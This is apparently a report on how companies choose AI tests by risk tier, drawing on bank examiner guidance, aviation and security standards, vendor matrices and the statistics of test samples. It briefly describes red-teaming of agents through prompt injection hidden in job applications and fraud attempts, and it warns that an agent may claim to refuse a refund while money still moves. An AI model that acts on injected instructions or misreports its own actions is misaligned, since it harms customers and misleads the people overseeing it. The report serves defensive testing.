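### The framework for US bank examiners

The examiner framework that the OCC released on 4 November 2026 covers AI in banks in much more detail but sets almost no fixed requirements. It has 16 components, from data governance to cybersecurity. The OCC considers it most applicable to generative AI and agents. For other models, the OCC points examiners to the principles in its *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). That bulletin accompanied new joint guidance from three bank regulators and withdrew the model risk guidance of 2011.

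A bank may classify each use before deployment and again after a material change. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors a bank could consider: the consequences of the decision, whether they are reversible, the effect on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well people can explain the output, where the system came from, what it has permission to do, and which other systems depend on it or feed into it. If a bank ran the refund agent, the agent's permission to pay customers would raise its tier, while being able to recover some mistaken payments might lower it. The OCC does not require a particular formula for combining the factors.

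The OCC calls its tiering method and tier definitions "illustrative" and does not require banks to adopt either. A Canadian department with a Level III system must leave the final decision to a person, but a bank that places an agent in its top tier faces no equivalent rule. The OCC writes that a use with greater consequences "may warrant" more human oversight, tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation.

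The framework distinguishes two forms of oversight. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice between them depends partly on volume. The refund agent handles about 250 conversations a day, and an employee who has to approve refunds all day may stop reading them carefully. That would be a reason for the company to require approval only for large refunds, and to test whether the employee catches bad ones.

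Under the testing component, how rigorously a bank tests may depend on how material the use is. Other components indicate what it might test. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may test whether staff can detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. Monitoring can cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, such as a successful fraud. The framework also raises the possibility of treating an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, the set of points through which an attacker could do damage. Giving the agent a new tool would then be a reason to repeat the security tests, even if the model stays the same.

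Another component covers documentation and auditability. A system is auditable if someone who did not build or run it can reconstruct what it did and on what authority. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is for, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must step in. An examiner could then pick one $90 refund and ask for the customer's request, the version of the agent, the order record it consulted, the rule that allowed the payment, and the latest test of that rule. If any of these is missing, the examiner has found a gap without having to test the agent.

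In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. At the company of 40, a junior employee from another team might be independent enough but lack the expertise and standing.

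According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Under an OCC rule on supervisory guidance, examiners will not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with such guidance, but they may cite the guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. A bank still has a practical reason to know the framework, since an examiner who finds an untested agent moving money can object that the practice is unsafe.

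Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. A bank that bases its tiers on one set of examples may have to explain them to examiners who are used to a different set.

### Aircraft software

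Aviation ties checking to risk much more strictly. DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for developing and verifying aircraft software. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome on its own |
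| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

The manufacturer assigns the level through a safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, and the aviation authority has to accept it. The authority or its appointed representatives then review the evidence that the software meets each objective.

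The number of objectives understates the difference between the top three levels. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but someone other than the author has to verify about 30 objectives at Level A, about 20 at Level B and only a handful at Level C. The code coverage requirements also get stricter from Level C to Level A.

Stricter coverage requires more tests. Suppose a program pays a refund only if the order exists, the amount is at most $100 and the purchase is less than 30 days old. One test in which all three conditions are true runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the program does not pay, for a total of two. Level A needs four tests, one in which all three conditions are true and three in which only one condition is false, a different one each time. These four tests show that each condition can block a refund by itself.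 Even Level A does not require testing all eight combinations of the three conditions.

DO-178C is therefore one of the few schemes in which a definite rule leads to more tests at a higher tier. The number of tests still depends on the program, because software with more conditions needs more.

### Depth and coverage in security assessments

NIST has a more structured method for computer security than for AI. For each information system, US agencies rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. NIST's baselines then assign about 150 security controls to a low-impact system, 290 to a moderate one and 370 to a high one. The moderate and high baselines include independent assessors, and the high one also includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break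 in. Agencies can tailor the baselines.

NIST Special Publication 800-53A, last revised in 2022, explains how to assess these controls. An assessor can examine documents and equipment, interview people, or test. Each method has two settings, depth and coverage, each of which can be basic, focused or comprehensive.

Depth is how closely the assessor looks. Basic testing uses no knowledge of how the system works inside, focused testing uses some, and comprehensive testing uses extensive knowledge. Coverage is how much the assessor looks at. Basic coverage takes a representative sample, focused coverage adds particularly important items, and comprehensive coverage also enlarges the sample.

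Keeping the two settings separate also helps with AI testing. For the screening tool, the company could read the full records of 20 decisions or compare only the outcomes of 2,000. Reading the records might reveal that the tool gives weight to graduation year. Comparing the outcomes could reveal a difference between age groups that 20 decisions would be too few to show. A policy that requires only "thorough testing" would not specify which check to do.

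NIST expects depth and coverage to increase with the assurance an organisation needs, but the organisation chooses the values. SP 800-53A does not give a sample size for "comprehensive". The scheme fixes the list of controls but leaves the amount of checking for each one to judgement.

### Why these methods transfer only in part

The aviation method depends on a close connection between what engineers want the software to do, the code they write and the tests they run. In a conventional program, each refund condition is visible in the code, so a tester can see which conditions the tests have exercised. A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers set during training, and the code that uses them carries out almost the same operations for every input. Testing the screening tool on a single job application could therefore achieve nearly full statement coverage, but testers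 would still know almost nothing about how it treats the next applicant.

Requirements are also hard to specify. Nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising a good applicant, as engineers can for when a program should pay a refund. This is one reason to use a learned system, but it means testers have to rely on examples and human judgements. Their results are estimates for applicants similar to those in the sample.

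An engineer who edits one condition in a conventional program can usually trace which tests the edit affects, but retraining a model can change its answers to questions that seem unrelated to the new data. A language model may also give two different answers to the same request, so one successful test doesn't show that the next attempt will succeed.

The security method transfers somewhat better, because assessors can examine records, interview staff and sample a model's outputs without code coverage. Its deepest setting is harder to apply, because a tester learns far less from a model's internal numbers than from source code, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to see those numbers. Aviation regulators are working on a replacement for the missing link between requirements and code. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed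 "learning assurance", which focuses on the quality of the data, the training process and evidence that the model works on inputs it has not seen.

Much of the older logic still applies. An organisation can still base the tier on the worst plausible harm, fix the checks for each tier in advance, and require more independent checking for the highest tiers. It can also move some safety rules out of the model. If the refund agent only proposes refunds and a small conventional program enforces the three conditions, the company can test that program to the Level A coverage standard with four tests. A fraudster who tricks the language model still could not get $20,000, provided the program checks the real order record and limits repeated claims. The company would then need statistical tests mainly for behaviour the program does not control, such as how often the agent turns away customers with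 valid claims.

### What legal protection the frameworks give

Following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 is usually voluntary, but a few US states have given it some legal value. The best-known example was Colorado's AI law of 2024, which covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The law gave companies an affirmative defence if they could prove that they had found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had otherwise complied with a recognised framework. It named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

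The defence therefore rewarded companies for looking for their own failures. A certificate alone would not have been enough, because the company also had to discover and cure the violation. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026. Companies can no longer rely on the original defence, and older compliance guides that still include it are out of date.

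Texas has a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. It can protect a company that discovers a violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. But the Texas law mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If the screening tool rejected older applicants by accident, the company would probably face a more serious legal threat from employment discrimination law, under which following NIST is not in itself a defence.

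Other states refer to such frameworks without offering a legal defence. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls, and the policy must consider guidance such as NIST's. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety practices. Neither law sets a minimum number of tests.

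A defence based on the NIST framework is also hard to prove, because "substantial compliance" with such a flexible framework has no obvious pass mark. A company would have the strongest claim if it could show a documented risk tolerance, tests matched to it, and the reasons for anything it left out.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show that a system conforms to the EU AI Act, because the Act targets individual systems, as the AIQI Consortium also points out. A company's management system could be certified while its screening tool still lacked the accuracy statement or signed test reports that the Act requires. The certification audit also doesn't replace a notified body's assessment where the Act requires one.

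Under the Act, a provider that applies a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. But a standard creates this presumption only if the EU requested it for that purpose and has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, so adoption as a European standard is not enough. The European edition of the ISO/IEC standard has no annex linking its clauses to the Act, although harmonised standards normally include one.

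European standards bodies have been writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. They released a draft for comment in October 2025. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse many of its policies, audit procedures and records under the new standard, but it would still have to check them against the Act's requirements for each high-risk system.

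## Choosing the tests for each tier

After assigning its systems to tiers, a company has to decide which tests each tier needs. It can copy from matrices and checklists published by vendors, non-profits and practitioners, which are more specific than NIST and ISO about which tests to run, how often, and who should run them. But the publishers mostly based their figures on their own judgement, and two systems in the same tier may need very different tests.

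### The usual matrix

A typical matrix has three to five risk tiers down the side and five kinds of check across the top.

| Kind of check | How it works | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | Software sends the system prepared inputs and scores the outputs | The refund agent overpays when an order includes a discount |
| Red teaming | People or other AI systems deliberately try to make the system fail | A made-up story gets a refund for an order that does not exist |
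| Human review | People judge a sample of outputs, or approve each output before it takes effect | A summary is accurate but leaves out the main decision |
| Outside assessment | Someone from another organisation tests the system or checks the company's tests | The company never tested the agent with refunds switched on |
| Monitoring | The company tracks the system while people use it | Wrong refunds become more common after a model update |

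A low tier might need only a short automated evaluation and light monitoring, while the top tier needs all five. Outside assessment overlaps with the other columns, because an outside firm can run an automated evaluation or a red-team exercise. An entry of "external review" in the matrix's top row therefore does not specify whether the reviewer has to test the system itself.

### A matrix with pass marks

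One of the most detailed public matrices belongs to FSI-AgentGov, a framework for AI agents that US financial firms build with Microsoft's tools. It has a commercial link to those tools. FSI-AgentGov's *CSA Positioning Guide* teaches Microsoft's architects and account teams how to present the framework to financial customers. (CSA here stands for Cloud Solution Architect.)

The framework sorts agents into three zones. The tests and figures below come from *Control 2.5*, its page on testing, and the rows on oversight and approval come from *Zones and Tiers*. Hallucinations are false statements that a model makes up.

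| | Zone 1: personal | Zone 2: team | Zone 3: enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Basic functional test and a security scan | Full test suite | Comprehensive tests with independent review |
| Test questions with known answers | No minimum | 50 or more, recommended | 150 or more, mandatory |
| Hallucination rate | No limit | Under 5% | Under 2% |
| Human oversight | Optional | Recommended | Mandatory |
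| Who approves the agent | Its creator | A manager | A governance committee and the legal department |

The framework does not explain how its figures were chosen. At 95% confidence, 150 questions are just enough to support the 2% limit, and only if the agent hallucinates on none of them.

Agents in Zones 2 and 3 also need to pass about 95% of their tests overall, but an agent can meet this rule and still have a serious weakness. The December 2025 beta of *Control 2.5* includes an example test plan for a customer service agent, with 50 functional tests, 20 security tests and 15 bias tests. If four of the security tests ended in successful attacks and the agent passed the other 81 tests, its overall pass rate would be 95.3%, even though it had failed a fifth of its security tests. *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates*, another part of the framework, allows no open critical or high-severity defects,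 so it would stop the release if someone rated the failures that severely. A separate pass mark for each kind of test would be safer.

The framework's method of choosing a zone doesn't suit every system either. Its scorecard gives up to two points for each of six factors: data sensitivity, number of users, business impact, external access, regulation and data sources. An agent that scores seven or more belongs in Zone 3. Some features, such as access by customers, put an agent in Zone 3 whatever its score, so the refund agent would be there.

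The screening tool would score six or seven, depending on whether the company counts applications as regulated data or ordinary internal data. That one point would determine whether the tool gets an independent review. The score is low partly because the scorecard counts users, and rejected applicants are not users. The framework was written for financial firms and makes lending decisions, but not hiring decisions, an automatic trigger for Zone 3. A company that copies the scorecard should add triggers for its own most harmful uses.

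### Checklists without a full matrix

The other well-known schemes each cover part of the usual matrix. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, from the security non-profit OWASP, is a free list of 191 security requirements in 12 chapters. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a page from the assurance company LRQA, recommends the list to product and engineering teams as well as security staff. Security firms can earn money by assessing systems against it.

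Each AISVS requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, which would include the refund agent and the screening tool. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other systems that need to withstand sophisticated attacks. One requirement is to verify that an agent's login credentials change on a defined schedule. A tester can answer yes or no without deciding what error rate is acceptable. But the standard covers only security and has no chapter on fairness between groups, so meeting the requirements of a high level would reveal little about how the screening tool treats older applicants.

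AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, puts more weight on outside testing. It requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its intended scope, hallucinations, risks that the customer defines, and unsafe tool calls. Tool calls are actions the agent takes through other software, such as paying a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops the standard, included these requirements in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

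What an agent can do determines which of these quarterly tests apply to it, and AIUC-1 has no risk tiers. For example, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists that test as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. A text agent that recommends lunch menus would face the same quarterly test as one that gives financial advice, although the testers should base their methods and scope on each agent's risks.

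AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. Accredited auditors assess the company's controls, but AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. It therefore relies partly on its own work when it decides whether to certify an agent. AIUC acknowledges the related danger that depending on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence".

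The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, has a longer list. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the related assurance programme. At Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire about its own controls and can add an automated check of the answers. Level 2 requires an independent assessment.

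These are assurance levels, not risk tiers. A supplier could publish a Level 1 self-assessment of a very risky agent, so "Level 1" does not mean "low risk". The Cloud Security Alliance also has a financial interest in the programme, since it publishes a pricing guide for it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, publishes voluntary testing guidance. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on a pilot with more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60. IMDA both promotes and regulates the country's technology industry, but it does not sell tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on 17 applications in the pilot, 12 of them for internal users. Companies preferred test data made for the particular use and rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the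 content safety of applications for external users.

That preference makes sense for the company of 40. No public benchmark contains its refund rules or meetings, so a high score on one would be weak evidence that its tools work. Ready-made tests can still help with general risks. IMDA's toolkit includes one that checks whether an application discloses data it should keep private. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the software converts the score into a grade from A to E. The company would have to decide which grade each tier needs.

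### How the matrices compare with NIST and ISO

| | Who sets the tier | Are tests named? | Are there pass marks? | Does independence rise with risk? | How can a company skip a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The organisation | Only as suggestions | No | Partly. NIST calls for someone other than the front-line developers at every level, and for wider consultation where risk tolerance requires it | By recording the risks it will not measure |
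| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | No | No | No | By justifying the exclusion of a control, or by not including the test in its plan |
| FSI-AgentGov | The organisation, with a scorecard and automatic triggers | Yes | Yes | Yes. Zone 3 needs an independent review | By keeping the agent in a lower zone |
| OWASP AISVS | The organisation | Yes, as security requirements | Not as part of the levels | Not as part of the levels | By choosing a lower level |
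| AIUC-1 | Nobody, as it has no risk tiers | Yes | No general ones | No. Outsiders test every certified agent | By leaving out an optional requirement, or one for a capability the agent lacks |

Like NIST and ISO, the tiered schemes call for more work on riskier systems and treat the context of use as important. Companies that sell testing or cloud services also support this principle. Jim Zuber, chief technology officer of the testing firm QualityLogic, writes in *Here's an AI Risk Management Framework We Really Like* that a system that can affect someone's health, credit or civil rights needs far more scrutiny than a low-stakes internal tool. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, AWS's guidance for customers who build agents, recommends controlling changes in proportion to risk. JPMorgan Chase, which uses AI agents rather than selling tests for them, lists "escalation boundaries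 for higher-risk actions" among its practices.

Zuber also describes a Cyber Risk Institute framework for financial firms, which has about 230 control objectives and assigns them according to how far a firm has adopted AI. Its stages are therefore closer to maturity tiers than to risk tiers. A firm new to AI could still choose a dangerous first project, so it should check the risk of each system separately.

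The matrices go beyond the standards mainly by naming tests and setting frequencies, though the frequencies differ. AIUC-1 requires outside tests every three months. HITRUST, which runs a security certification programme, requires red teaming, penetration testing or a similar assessment before a new model or new or significantly modified infrastructure goes live, and at least once a year after that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also sets a minimum of once every 12 months, for independent audits of controls. Neither NIST nor ISO favours three months over twelve. A company can reasonably choose either, but should base the choice on how quickly the system and the attacks on it change.

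The standards are more demanding than the FSI-AgentGov matrix in two respects. Under NIST's Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve someone other than the front-line developers, whereas the matrix lets the creator of a Zone 1 agent test it informally and approve it alone. NIST also calls for organisations to list the risks they leave unmeasured. If a matrix only lists the tests for each tier, users can follow every row and not notice that a risk is missing.

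### Checking claims of alignment

A supplier that calls its matrix "aligned with NIST" may have mapped it to NIST's provisions in detail or only mentioned NIST in passing. To check, a buyer can ask which provisions the supplier means and compare their wording with the matrix.

FSI-AgentGov's *Control 2.5 — Verification & Testing Playbook* opens with a notice that it helps firms meet expectations from a list of rules and standards, including NIST's Measure function and ISO/IEC 42001, but it doesn't specify which outcomes or clauses. Measure has 22 outcomes, and the matrix clearly contributes to at least three: Measure 2.5 on validity and reliability, 2.7 on security and 2.11 on fairness. The matrix falls short of Measure 1.3 in Zone 1.

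Giving different tests to different zones is a good way to satisfy ISO/IEC 42001's control A.6.2.4, which requires criteria for using verification and validation measures. But a firm that follows the matrix exactly would still need to do the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 to conform to the standard, because none of the scorecard's six factors measures how badly the agent could harm an individual.

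OWASP accurately describes AISVS as a list of technical controls and leaves governance to NIST and ISO. But it goes too far in saying that AISVS supplies the controls "that AI RMF references", because NIST's outcomes do not refer to a particular set of controls. AISVS results could support Measure 2.7, but a company would need other evidence for most of the framework.

A supplier that mentions NIST may also be referring to a document other than the AI Risk Management Framework. AIUC-1, for example, suggests basing red teaming on NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning. A supplier could use that classification and truthfully say that its testing "draws on NIST" without having defined a risk tolerance. AIUC-1 cites the 2023 edition of the classification, but NIST published a newer one in March 2025.

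The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) has a more formal basis for its claim, because it announced a mapping between its controls and ISO/IEC 42001 when it launched the assurance programme. Still, a supplier can reach Level 2 by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 information security certificate, without having one for AI management. A buyer who needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore ask for it by name.

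### A test plan for the three systems

The example plan below uses invented figures. The summariser is in the low tier and the screening tool in the high tier. The refund agent is also in the high tier, because a small error in the estimated fraud rate would put it there.

The last column shows where each check comes from:

- "ISO" means that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a check of this general kind, unless the company has justified leaving out the control.
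- "NIST" means that NIST calls for the check but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it. Following NIST is voluntary.
- "Choice" means that neither framework calls for it.

The company chooses the method, the number of cases and the frequency in every row. The pairings partly follow the crosswalk on NIST's website, with corrections where it leaves out a closer match.

**Meeting summariser (low tier)**

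| Check | What the company does | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | None, because a person can read the whole sample | Measure 2.1 | A.6.2.4 | Choice |
| Red teaming | None, because only staff use the tool, and the company records this reason | Measure 1.1 | A.6.2.4 | Choice |
| Human review | A colleague who did not build the tool compares 20 summaries with recordings | Measure 1.3 and 2.5 | A.6.2.4 | ISO for the test, NIST for the choice of colleague |
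| Outside assessment | None | Measure 1.3 | No direct requirement | Choice |
| Monitoring | Staff report mistakes, and the owner asks managers twice a year how they use the summaries | Measure 2.4 | A.6.2.6 | ISO |

If only ISO/IEC 42001 applied, the developer could check the summaries against the recordings. Having a colleague do this instead takes little extra effort and also satisfies the NIST framework. The question to managers may be the most valuable check, because it could reveal a riskier use.

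**Refund agent (high tier)**

| Check | What the company does | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | Software runs prepared conversations on a copy of the payment system and compares each payment with the correct amount | Measure 2.3 and 2.5 | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5 | ISO |
| Red teaming | A colleague from another team plays the fraudster before release and after every change to the model or its tools | Measure 2.7 | A.6.2.4 | NIST |
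| Human review | An employee approves refunds over $50, and testers slip in bad ones to see whether the employee stops them | Map 3.5, Measure 1.2 | 6.1.3, 8.3 | Choice for the approval, ISO for checking that it works |
| Outside assessment | A security firm attacks the agent before the first release and once a year | Measure 1.3 | No direct requirement | Choice |
| Monitoring | The company logs every payment and pauses the agent if the daily total is unusually high | Measure 2.4 and 2.6 | A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8 | ISO |

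NIST's suggestions for Measure 2.7, which myctrl.tools reproduces, include using red teams to look for gaps between a system's claimed and actual performance. If the company tells customers that the agent never pays without a valid order, the colleague should try to make it pay without one.

AIUC's submission uses almost the same example. The risk is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund. The company limits which tools the agent can use and how much it can pay, and records each tool call. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC also recommends relying on records of what an agent did, because the agent's displayed reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The tester should therefore check whether money moved, even if the agent said it had refused the refund.

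**Screening tool (high tier)**

| Check | What the company does | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | Someone outside the project compares the tool's decisions with recruiters' on 2,000 applications, by age group | Measure 2.5 and 2.11 | A.6.1.2, A.6.2.4 | ISO for a test, NIST for measuring fairness |
| Red teaming | Testers hide instructions to the model in some applications, and change only the graduation year in others | Measure 2.7 and 2.11 | A.6.2.4 | NIST |
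| Human review | A recruiter reviews every rejection, and testers add fictitious strong applicants to see whether the recruiter rescues them | Map 3.5, Measure 1.2 | 6.1.3, 8.3 | Choice for the review, ISO for checking that it works |
| Outside assessment | A specialist in hiring rechecks a sample of the recruiters' judgements once a year | Measure 1.3 | No direct requirement | Choice |
| Monitoring | The company compares rejection rates by age group every month and lets applicants report problems | Measure 2.4 and 3.3 | A.6.2.6, A.8.3 | ISO |

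The two high-tier systems have the same five kinds of check, but the tests have little in common. A test for refund fraud would not reveal age bias, or vice versa. The tier helps the company decide how much checking a system needs and how independent the checkers should be. The harms in the impact assessment determine what to test for. A matrix that assigned "red teaming" to the high tier without specifying those harms could lead a busy team to run the same attacks on both systems.

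Both plans use human review as a safeguard, and it needs testing too. Neither framework requires a recruiter to review every rejection, but once the company chooses this review as a risk treatment, clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to verify that it works. Testing with fictitious applicants is fair because no real person loses a job if the recruiter misses a wrongful rejection.

Other choices can also become duties. If the company writes an annual attack by outside testers into its management system as a necessary control, clause 8.1 requires the company to carry it out. So a small company should avoid copying an ambitious matrix that it can't follow. It could commit to fewer tests at first and add more as it learns which ones find problems.

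The company could save money on outside attacks against the refund agent if it let a small conventional program enforce the refund rules. It could then hire the security firm only when it gives the agent a new tool or raises the refund limit. The company can't do the same for the screening tool, because no simple program can check whether the tool has rejected a good applicant.

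## How many tests are enough and when to repeat them

An organisation can calculate how many tests it needs from the highest failure rate it will accept and the level of confidence it wants. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, it needs 299 independent tests without a failure. The result applies only to situations like those tested, and may no longer hold once the system or its use changes.

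### From a limit to a number of tests

Suppose the refund agent makes a wrong refund in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n independent, randomly chosen conversations include no wrong refunds is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a test of 299 conversations has about a 5% chance of finding no wrong refunds (0.99^299), and if p is higher, the chance is smaller. After 299 conversations with no wrong refunds, the company can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 1%.

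To find the limit for any number of clean conversations, the company sets the chance of a clean result to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
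|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. Higher confidence also takes more tests. For the 1% limit, the company would need 230 clean trials at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%. It could require higher confidence in its higher tiers.

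Small samples can be enough for a low tier. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test with no false detections in 20 cases, which puts the upper limit on the false detection rate at 13.9%. The test passed because the tolerance, set in advance, was 20%. If the company's check of 20 meeting summaries finds no misreported decisions, the true error rate could likewise be almost one in seven. That may be acceptable for a tool whose users can correct it, but the company should record "below 13.9%" instead of "no errors".

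A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. The table shows three tests that each rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. The last column assumes an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it runs 299 conversations, finds one failure, and then runs another 174 to try to pass under the second row. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Some statistical methods allow for repeated looks at the results, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one, which requires somewhat larger samples.

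*CORE-RL* (2026) points out that the number of tests needed rises steeply when a system is only slightly better than its limit. In its second test, the screening tool rejected eight of 200 suitable older applicants, or 4%, and the company's limit is 5%. But the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 7%. To show that the true rate is below 5%, the company would need more than 1,300 suitable older applicants with the same 4% result. A company of 40 people may never have that many, so it should state in its approval that the tool met the limit in the sample and that the true rate may be higher.

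The number of trials needed also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems for regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which it describes as notoriously conservative. That formula needs 14,979 trials without a failure, rather than 299, to rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence. A policy that specifies "95% confidence" should therefore also name the formula.

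### When tests resemble one another

The calculation assumes that each test result is independent of the others. Test writers often break this assumption by writing a few templates and varying the details. If the refund agent handles one request about a late parcel correctly, it will probably handle nine similar ones correctly.

A standard correction divides the number of tests by a "design effect":

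effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the company writes ten prompts from each of 30 templates, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 prompts count as about 81 independent ones. If all 300 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.6% instead of 1%.

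Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. With the same figures, that model gives a limit of about 2.3%, so the company would miss its 1% target with either method. The company can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. It has to use earlier runs that had some failures or make a cautious assumption.

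Adding templates helps much more than adding variants. By the design-effect formula, if results within a template have a correlation of 0.3, 30 templates are equivalent to at most 100 independent prompts, however many variants the company adds. At the same correlation, 111 templates with ten variants each would be equivalent to 300.

Dependence can be just as strong when testers repeat the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so the 2,400 answers counted as only 407 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026) had 225 test items and 6,750 runs, and treating every run as independent would have understated the standard error by a factor of about 5.5. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the effect was negligible in a collection of human ratings where prompts rarely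 recurred.

Published results can be hard to use for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI figure covers repeated attempts at a single task, while in a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly as n in the formula. A buyer should ask a supplier for the number of different prompts, repeats and failures, because "0%" alone could mean no failures in 20 tests or in 20,000.

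### Why a clean result can mislead

Larger samples do not help if the test inputs differ from real ones. Suppose one in ten of the refund agent's customers writes in Spanish, the agent gets a fifth of those conversations wrong, and the company tests only in English. The agent could pass 30,000 tests and still fail in 2% of real conversations. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets had an average textual similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

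Attackers cause a different problem because they keep trying until something works. If each attempt on the refund agent had an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster would have a 26% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. About one attack in 30 worked, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

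The company should therefore count a whole attack campaign as one trial, even when, as Kaur explains, an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply. The company can make a campaign more informative by first measuring the testers' skill on a copy of the agent with a known weakness. Suppose they break the weak copy in nine campaigns out of ten and a sound agent in one out of ten. If they then fail to break the real agent in one campaign, the odds that it is weak fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get as much evidence on whether a failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

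There is still little official guidance on how many tests are enough or when to repeat them. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red teaming and tests of AI agents from its scope.

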